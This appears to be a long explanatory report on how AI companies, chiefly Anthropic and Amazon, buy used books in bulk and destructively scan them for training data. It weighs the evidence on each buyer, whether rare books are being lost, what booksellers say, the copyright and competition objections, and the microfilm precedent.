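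Two shipments from Europe support the claim too. In February and April 2026, the British branch of Better World Books sent 13.7 and 12.7 tons of used books across the Atlantic to Datamation. The Korea Daily describes Datamation as the company that scans books for Anthropic, which goes further than the scanning proposal in the court record. At 400 grams a book, the shipments held about 66,000 volumes. A contractor working at the rates Anthropic had requested would process them in 4 to 17 working days.

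The newspaper does not report that the shipping papers name Anthropic, and Datamation may scan books for other clients. Still, a supplier and a scanning company that both work for Anthropic were moving used books between them in 2026. The route also makes legal sense, because Alsup's ruling offers more protection to a company that scans the books in the United States. Emily Hudson, an intellectual property specialist at Oxford, told the BBC that the starting point under British law is that a company needs permission both to build a training library and to train on it.

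There is therefore more evidence for Gonzalez's use of the present tense than he cited. Anthropic's agent was still buying books two months before his essay, and in July the company described its book purchases as ongoing. His description of warehouses full of books waiting to be cut remains unconfirmed for August 2026, because nobody has published dated evidence from inside one.

Anthropic may also have a Japanese supplier. The magazine Nikkei Business reported on 4 September 2026 that court documents include a sales contract between Anthropic and Nippan, a large Japanese book distributor, according to オルタナティブコンピュータ's *法廷資料が暴いた「紙書籍バルク調達」の衝撃* (2026), a post on a consultant's blog.

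### How strong the case is against each buyer

The table grades separately whether a company bought books in bulk and whether it did so to train AI, because the reporting often treats these as one question. "Documented" means a contract, a court record or the company's own statement confirms the answer. "Traced" means someone followed the books or their shipping papers. "Suspected" means the evidence is circumstantial, such as the pattern of orders.

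| Buyer | Bought books in bulk | Did so for AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Documented for 2024 and 2025; traced to June 2026 | Documented |
| Amazon | Documented, with one order traced to VGT3 | Suspected, with strong support |
| Zoom Books | Documented | Suspected, and denied |
| 2077AI | Documented request, no known purchase | Suspected |
| ISBNdb | Advertised a service, no known purchase | Advertised for this purpose; denies ever supplying books |
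| Alibris clients such as "Green Parrot Project" | Documented sales to an unknown buyer | Suspected |

More buyers may be identified. In August 2026 an unidentified American company wrote to the used-book businesses of two South Korean retailers, Yes24 and Aladdin, offering to buy books by the shipping container. Elon Musk's company xAI has said that it does not buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books, which leaves open whether it buys ordinary ones.

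Gonzalez was right that middlemen buy books for AI companies. But the middleman with the clearest link to a developer, Better World Books, is not one of the three companies he names. Better World Books is a well-known bookseller, so a shop that sells to it has no particular reason to be suspicious.

### Who said they wanted books from before 2022?

The idea that AI companies pay extra for pre-2022 books comes from ISBNdb's sales pages. 404 Media based its July headline on those pages, and reporters at several outlets then said that companies were buying the books because they contain no AI text. Anthropic did not give that reason in its statements to Fortune and the BBC, nor did Amazon give it to 404 Media.

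2077AI's spreadsheet is the best evidence that a buyer chose books by date to avoid AI-written text. Most of the books on it were from 2020 and 2021, which would suit a buyer who wanted recent research without such text. But the buyer could also have been filling a gap in a collection that was complete up to 2019, and Natalia's email doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The age of the books in the other orders is weaker evidence, because most of the stock in a used bookshop was printed before 2022, and a buyer choosing at random would also get mostly old books. The prices are also weak evidence. DuPont's customers accepted a 10% increase, which suggests they cared little about cost, but nobody has shown that a 2021 book sells for more than a comparable one from 2024.

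Anthropic's purchases in South Korea suggest that it had no strict rule about publication dates. It bought new copies from a wholesaler in 2025, and apparently again in 2026, with no reported limit on when the titles came out. Wholesalers also stock older titles, so some of the 200,000 books were probably published before ChatGPT. But buying second-hand would have been a safer way to avoid AI-written text. Amazon's sealed Japanese books raise the same doubt about whether Amazon had a strict date rule.

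## July to December 2026: the dispute over what is lost when books are destroyed

By late October 2026, the claim that AI companies were destroying the last copies of rare books still had almost no verifiable sourcing, as SmarterArticles pointed out. Most of the books that sellers describe sending to bulk buyers are common, or scarce on the market but safe in libraries. Signed copies and small-press books that few libraries own are a greater concern. Critics also object that the companies keep their scans private, so readers lose a paper copy and get no digital one, whether or not the book is rare.

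### How "old books" became "rare books"

Much of the discussion of rare books stems from one bookseller's account in 404 Media's July article. TechnoLlama, a blog on technology law, quotes the passage that seemed to be attracting the most attention, in which the bookseller described his stock as full of "rare, foreign language, and low circulation books", which would be harder to obtain if buyers destroyed them. He used to sell about 20 books in a good week and was now selling hundreds. He suspected AI companies but had no clear evidence.

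On 26 July an account on X posted a shortened version of the story, and Elon Musk replied the next day. According to SmarterArticles, dozens of outlets rewrote the story within 72 hours, many of them working from each other's versions. In 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*, the reporter complained that the viral post had misrepresented his article and caused "a fair bit of confusion".

The strongest version of the charge appeared in Udinmwen's *Millions of books face destruction as AI companies race for training data* (2026), on the technology site TechRadar. TechRadar promoted the article with the line that AI was "killing centuries-old book volumes that survived wars" and said that a data broker was shipping millions of rare books to AI labs. The broker was apparently ISBNdb, which is not known to have made any sales. The Week followed with Newkey-Burden's *AI companies are destroying rare books*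 (2026). The summary of The Wall Street Journal's *Rare-Book Sales Are Booming. They’re Getting Sliced Up and Fed to AI* is more careful, reporting only that sellers feared for irreplaceable books.

Anthropic's internal documents offer some support for the charge. A fact-check republished by Fakt Yoxla found that the company focused on "less common" and high-quality books. The fact-checkers could not establish what "less common" meant. It may have meant scarce books, or only books missing from the text Anthropic already had. Neither meaning contradicts the company's statement that it does not acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books, because a technical report from 1981 can be uncommon without being antiquarian.

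### How to check whether a book is rare

Anyone with a title and an internet connection can make three checks.

- **Copies for sale.** Sites such as AbeBooks combine the stock of thousands of dealers. A search shows how easily someone can buy the book now, but it misses private shelves and stock that dealers have not listed.
- **Library holdings.** A union catalogue combines the records of many libraries; WorldCat is the largest. It shows where copies should be, though libraries sometimes lose or discard a book without updating the record.
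- **Existing scans.** HathiTrust, Google Books and the Internet Archive hold tens of millions between them. A scan protects the text if the paper disappears, and a scan that is free to read also keeps the text public.

In *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI*, the bookseller Scott Brown names four books that he believes he sold to AI companies, for $439 in total: a 2006 book on analysing metals, two reference works on Pacific languages, and a first edition of Al Perkins's children's book *Tubby and the Poo-Bah*. He posted them to large warehouses in the middle of the United States and does not know what happened to them after that. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, downtownbrown, he wrote that one of the four was still in print, one was a somewhat scarce collectable, and the other two had been the only copies on the market. Those two are presumably the language books, since the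 collectable is *Tubby* and the metals book is the likeliest to be in print.

The language books were as scarce as a book can be by the market test, but less scarce by the other checks. Voorhoeve (1975), *Languages of Irian Jaya*, is in the union catalogue of Japanese academic libraries, with the ISBN that a bulk buyer would need. The University of Technology in Papua New Guinea lists a copy as on the shelf, and HathiTrust has a scan from the University of Virginia that anyone can read in full. The Papua New Guinea library also has Coppell (1981), *Austronesian and other languages of the Pacific and South-East Asia*, a catalogue of theses, and HathiTrust has a full scan of it from the University of California.

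If a buyer cut up Brown's copies, a linguist can still read both books for free but may wait years to buy either on paper. The buyer also paid a lot for text that was already online. If *Tubby* sold at its listed price of $150, the other three books cost an average of $96.

Two titles are a small sample, and both come from a university series that research libraries had good reason to collect. A book from outside academia would be a better test. Piper's *What's Actually Being Lost When AI Destroys Books* describes an Australian order that included a history of a Melbourne suburb. She counts the history among the ordinary books, but a local history printed for a few hundred residents could be much scarcer than a university monograph.

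### What ordering by ISBN protects

Buyers who order by ISBN get few books published before about 1970, which is strong evidence against TechRadar's claim about "centuries-old" volumes. A modern reprint of such a volume may have an ISBN, but destroying a reprint does not harm the original.

Brown notes that in the lawsuit, Anthropic's lawyers repeatedly defined a book as a written work with a 10- or 13-digit ISBN. He concludes that the company wanted most books published since about 1970, not one copy of every book ever printed. Lawyers write definitions to limit a lawsuit, so the definition doesn't prove that Anthropic followed it when buying books, but it is consistent with what sellers have noticed about the orders.

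A company that buys mixed pallets or library discards can still receive older books by accident. Workers can set aside a book without a barcode, but nobody outside the company knows whether they do.

The ISBN does not protect an unusual copy of a modern book. A bookseller commented on Brown's newsletter that a buyer had just ordered a signed limited edition containing a drawing by the cartoonist Robert Crumb. The seller sent the ordinary edition instead, with a partial refund. Another comment describes an attempt to buy a copy of *Futuria Fantasia* that Ray Bradbury had inscribed to a friend. The seller looked for an unsigned copy to send instead, but the dealer who had one refused to let it go to "the chipper". In both cases a person noticed what made the copy special, but a busy warehouse filling an automated order might have shipped it.

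Cutting up such a copy destroys evidence that a scan of another copy cannot replace. SmarterArticles cites guidance from the rare-books section of IFLA, the international library federation, on the bookplates, signatures, stamps and pencilled dealers' codes that show who owned a book and how it was used. A scanner may capture an image of a signature, but software that extracts text for training will usually discard it.

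### The numbers in proportion

Nobody has a complete count of the books that people throw away, but a rough estimate is possible for the United States. Shops there sold about 780 million print books in 2024. They can return unsold copies to publishers, and if they returned a fifth of what they received, that was about 195 million books. Publishers resell some of those and pulp others. American public libraries hold roughly 700 million printed books, and a common rule of thumb is to withdraw about 5% a year.

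| Route | Books a year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| American publishers pulping returned books | about 100 million | They pulp half of returns |
| American public libraries withdrawing stock | about 35 million | They withdraw 5% |
| Anthropic's scanning contractors | up to 4 million | They work at the highest rate it requested |
| Amazon's VGT3 site | 1.1 to 1.3 million | All its scanners run for one shift a day |

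On these figures, the two AI companies would account for about 4% as many books as the publishers and libraries discard. Including charity shops, which also throw out many books, would lower that percentage, and including other AI buyers would raise it. Libraries sell or give away many of the books they withdraw, so the comparison covers all discarded books, not only pulped ones. For comparison, builders in England mixed about 2.5 million pulped romance novels into the surface of one motorway, the M6 Toll, which opened in 2003.

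The totals are a poor measure of the risk to scarce titles, though. A publisher pulps thousands of copies of the same failed memoir, while a company building a training library wants one copy each of as many titles as possible. Destroying one copy barely reduces the supply of a common title, but it could leave no copies of a scarce one.

The table shows what would happen to three imaginary books if ten AI companies each bought and destroyed one copy of every title they could find.

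| Surviving copies | Copies for sale | Copies destroyed | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 500 | 10 | 19,990 |
| 15 | 3 | 3 | 12, all in libraries or private hands |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | None |

Brown has something like the middle row in mind when he writes that AI companies could exhaust the supply of tens of thousands of scarce books. He means the supply for sale, since he expects libraries to preserve almost all of these titles. His estimate also depends on how many companies are buying. He writes that many are, but so far there is strong evidence against only Anthropic and Amazon.

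A book can reach the bottom row only if no library has it. This is less likely for modern books because of legal deposit rules, such as the one requiring British publishers to send a copy of every printed book to the British Library. But small presses and self-published authors sometimes fail to comply, and not every country enforces its rules well. The books most at risk are those with an ISBN and a tiny print run, from places where libraries have little money. Such a title could vanish without anyone noticing, so the lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it seems that no book has been lost.

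### What booksellers say

Brown surveyed other dealers informally and found that most disliked the sales but many welcomed the money. One dealer had owned 80% of the books they sold to bulk buyers for 15 or 20 years, and had expected to throw out or give away most of them. A dealer in South Africa sold volumes of Afrikaans poetry, apartheid history and "obscure local histories". These sound like the sort of small-print-run titles that are most at risk, but without the bulk buyer the dealer would have sent them to landfill unscanned.

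A London dealer similarly told Westminster Extra's *‘AI behemoths’ buy books no one wants* that many of the books in his first large order had "languished on shelves", and that he did not believe anyone was buying a last copy to destroy it. Gloss, a bookseller interviewed for Kiowa County Press' *Destructive AI book scanning practices raise concern for rare books*, had received anonymous orders for obscure titles but none for books of antique value.

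Other dealers refuse to take part. One told Brown, "This isn't bookselling," after cancelling orders and taking "a massive hit" to the rating that online marketplaces give sellers for filling orders. Refusing is expensive for a shop that depends on those marketplaces or on a few large buyers. One seller quoted by EcommerceBytes made more than half of all sales to two companies, Zoom Books and CollegeBooksDirect.

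Most of the dealers Brown heard from sell ordinary stock but withhold books that are worth more as objects than as text. That rule does not settle what to do with one of his examples, an uncommon book on Chicana anarchism. Language models are biased towards ideas that occur often in their training text, so keeping the book from AI companies would leave its politics even less represented in the models. But selling it might deprive a future reader of the paper copy. Brown does not know which choice is right.

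In May 2026 Charlie Becker, whose parents opened Becker's Books in Houston, headed an issue of his newsletter "Is an AI company buying up all the used books?" and answered "I don't think so, not this time" (diagonal, *Every book we sell is lost forever*). By August he thought AI had something to do with the buying, according to *Suspicious orders at a Spring Branch-area bookstore, owner says* (Lodhia, 2026). One company had asked for 70 different books, including a manual for a 35-year-old computer program, and he noticed that the titles were not available online.

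Lodhia calls these books rare, but Piper reports that Becker describes them as cheap and plentiful non-fiction from the 1970s to the 1990s, such as an outdated guide to Denver. Both descriptions could be accurate if many copies are in attics but few are in shops, because few people list books that are in such low demand.

Becker tries to opt out when people buy books for reasons other than using them as books. He does not oppose AI, and is building an AI tool for used bookshops, as he explains in *Three "flavors" explain the different ways people love books*. He told Lodhia that rare books can also disappear through the ordinary trade, when a dealer resells one and a later owner liquidates it because it does not sell in time. He asks who should decide which books to preserve. At present, individual dealers largely make that decision, and they rarely have time to search library catalogues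 for a $9 book.

### Objections to the training itself

Alex Reisner doubted the more dramatic claims from the start. *Someone Is Mysteriously Snapping Up Used Books Around the World* (ayjay, 2026) reproduces a passage from his Atlantic essay of 5 August, in which he wrote that nobody knew how many orders came from AI companies or whether the buyers would destroy the books. He thought Anthropic's past conduct and 2077AI's attempted purchases made it "very possible". Piper reports that he could not find any bookseller with a record of an order from ISBNdb.

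He objects more firmly to what a chatbot does with a book. In the conclusion quoted by Washington Monthly, he argues that chatbots hide the work behind knowledge, weaken authors' incentives to write, keep experts from finding one another and give companies great power over what people can learn. For example, a chatbot can explain a method from a monograph on soil mechanics without naming the author or the colleagues she cites, so the user doesn't learn whom to ask about a harder case, as a reader of the book would.

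A chatbot that searches the web and links to its sources avoids some of this. The sources of text used in training are harder to credit, because the model draws on patterns from many documents at once. But Reisner's objections are to training on books at all, and would apply equally if Anthropic had scanned every book without damaging it. Washington Monthly nevertheless uses them to explain the anger at book destruction.

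The Copyright Alliance objects on behalf of copyright owners. *AI Developers’ Trail of Book Destruction*, by its head, Kupferschmid (2026), begins with the group's support for "responsible, ethical, and respectful" AI development. Germany's Publishers and Booksellers Association goes further, holding that any scanning without permission infringes copyright, according to Piper. A licence would satisfy a copyright owner even if the book were destroyed, so these groups only partly share the aims of people who want to save old books.

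### Ordinary books as heritage

Piper writes as someone concerned with conservation. She rejects the panic over the destroyed books, but she also disagrees with reporters who treated it as good news when they found that the books were mostly ordinary. She argues that a 1991 word-processor manual and millions of books like it are evidence of what ordinary people bought and read, and that librarians have never valued books for scarcity alone. She cites Kathryn James of Yale, who argued in The Guardian that American law protects buildings and artworks in ways it does not protect printed books.

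This is a good reason for libraries to keep examples of ordinary books, but it does not show that scanning threatens them. Historians need only some copies of a manual to survive, and a company that takes a single copy of a common title makes little difference. Piper's point that nobody is counting copies is stronger, because without a count no one will know when a common book has become scarce.

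In *AI Companies Are Destroying Books*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, Jack Nicastro (2026) makes the fullest case for destructive scanning. He argues that it turns paper into useful text, helps companies comply with copyright law and clears stock that shops might never sell. He adds that publishers can print more copies and that out-of-print books often remain plentiful. This is true of most of the books in the sellers' accounts. Reprinting is a weaker answer for scarce books, because the publisher may have closed, may have lost the files or may have no reason to print a book that sells two copies a year.

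A reader of Brown's newsletter put the defence differently. He wrote that neglect destroys far more books than AI companies do, and that a scanned book at least has some prospect of use.

At the other extreme, a bookseller called Bookhaven, quoted by EcommerceBytes, believes that destruction is part of the goal, so that AI will be the "sole proprietor of all knowledge". Anthropic could not achieve this by buying a copy or two of each title while libraries and rival companies hold others. But Brown quotes an internal document, "books will be cut to provide cost effective conversion", which is direct evidence for Washington Monthly's claim that Anthropic cut up books to save money.

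### Scans that nobody else can read

On 21 August 2026 more than a dozen civil society groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, to investigate AI firms' destruction of books. They included the Demand Progress Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, according to Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026). In their letter, quoted by Common Dreams, the groups complain that the process "leaves only the digitized text in the company's proprietary database".

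MLex's *AI industry book destruction merits US FTC antitrust probe* (2026) reports that the groups call this "hoard-and-destroy" and suggest it may be an unfair method of competition. Their theory is that a rich company can buy a scarce resource and destroy what it has used, so later rivals must pay more or go without. Nicastro replies that human-written text is not so scarce and that there is no evidence of AI companies using their buying power to drive up book prices.

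His argument is stronger for now. One book is far too little text to affect competition between models, so a company would have to remove millions of titles from the market to hurt a rival. Several companies also appear to be buying books at once. The letter's theory would be stronger if a company bought the only copies of a whole class of text, such as most of the printed books in a small language.

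Goldin, a librarian, argues that when the only surviving copy of a book is inside a closed system, readers cannot check what a chatbot tells them about it. She adds that there is no record of which titles the companies took. This is overstated for Anthropic, which catalogued its scans, although outsiders cannot see the catalogue.

Copyright explains much of the secrecy about the text itself. If Anthropic put its scans online, it would lose the protection of Judge Alsup's reasoning that each scan merely replaced a paper copy. Lending them one reader at a time would be no safer after the appeals court's decision against the Internet Archive. The technology writer Molly White has criticised that decision for accepting, without evidence of actual harm, that lending harmed publishers, but it remains a serious obstacle to turning private scans into a public library.

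Anthropic could still release its scans of any books that are out of copyright, and ask the copyright owners of out-of-print titles for permission to release those scans too. It could publish a list of the ISBNs it has scanned, because copyright does not protect bare facts. Librarians could then compare the list with their catalogues to find the titles that now need protection. Companies could also check library holdings before cutting up books and give the scarcest ones to a library, which would raise no copyright question.

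### The microfilm precedent

American libraries have destroyed printed originals on a large scale before. From the mid-twentieth century, many photographed their newspapers and brittle books on microfilm, a roll of tiny images read through a magnifying machine, and then discarded the paper. Nicholson Baker attacked the practice in *Double Fold* (2001), named after a test in which librarians folded the corner of a page back and forth to see when it broke. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Baker argues that libraries threw out sound paper because of a pseudoscientific belief about its decay and got expensive, inferior copies in exchange.

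Librarians replied that wood-pulp paper does become brittle, that they had limited money and space, and that film let far more people read a newspaper held in one city. Baker still had strong evidence of loss. Libraries kept discarding original newspapers even as they became scarce, and dealers cut up some of the ones they bought. According to the review, some newspapers from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries no longer exist on paper.

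These losses happened partly because each library could assume that another was keeping the original. The same reasoning is still common. In mooreds (2026), *A dumpster arrived behind my university's library*, an online discussion of library discards, one reader sees no practical reason to keep an unborrowed book if another library in the lending network has it. That works only if the other library knows it is supposed to keep its copy. Groups of research libraries now sign shared print agreements, in which named members promise to keep particular volumes for decades.

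Project Panama differs from microfilming in ways that favour each side. Libraries were discarding collections that people had trusted them to keep, whereas Anthropic had no duty to preserve the books it bought, and other copies usually remained on the market. But readers could visit a library and use the microfilm, while nobody outside Anthropic can read its scans. If one of its books were the last copy, the public would lose the text as well as the paper.

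### Responses up to December 2026

Companies in the book trade have mostly tried to control who buys books. Ingram Content Group, a large American distributor, offered publishers a way to exclude their books from sales for AI training. It admitted that it could not guarantee this because so many buyers are anonymous, Piper reports. The Korean distributor that supplied Anthropic now refuses such sales, but neither measure covers second-hand copies.

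Dawn Albinger, president of the Australian and New Zealand Association of Antiquarian Booksellers, said in late July that there were no confirmed cases in Australia and that members were watching the issue. She suggested distance and shipping costs as one reason, according to Gay Pages SA's *AI labs buy, scan, shred millions of rare books* (2026). Piper's account of Australian bulk orders suggests that distance offered little protection.

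The FTC letter is the most formal complaint in the United States, but it does not oblige the agency to act. *AI Companies Accused of Destroying Books for Model Training, Prompting FTC Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, repeats the letter's warning about rare or final copies. The entry is an AI-generated summary that does not represent the OECD's official views, so it adds no evidence that anyone has destroyed such a copy.

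*Research Library Collections and AI* notes that the Library Copyright Alliance, which speaks for American libraries on copyright, considers training AI on copyrighted works fair use. Libraries rely on fair use for their own scanning, so they have good reason to defend it even if they dislike a company destroying the books it scans. Some librarians would rather offer an alternative. Dan Cohen, a historian who runs the library at Northeastern University, argued in 2024 that AI companies badly need what libraries "have in abundance". His library later joined Authors Alliance in planning a public-interest collection of books for AI training.

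The closest any AI company came to offering preservation was Musk's instruction to his engineers to scan rare volumes "the hard way", without destroying them. The instruction covers only rare books, and someone would still have to recognise a book as rare before it was cut. Anthropic's statement about rare and antiquarian books and Amazon's about buying through commercial channels contain nothing about depositing scans, keeping the paper or publishing a list of titles.
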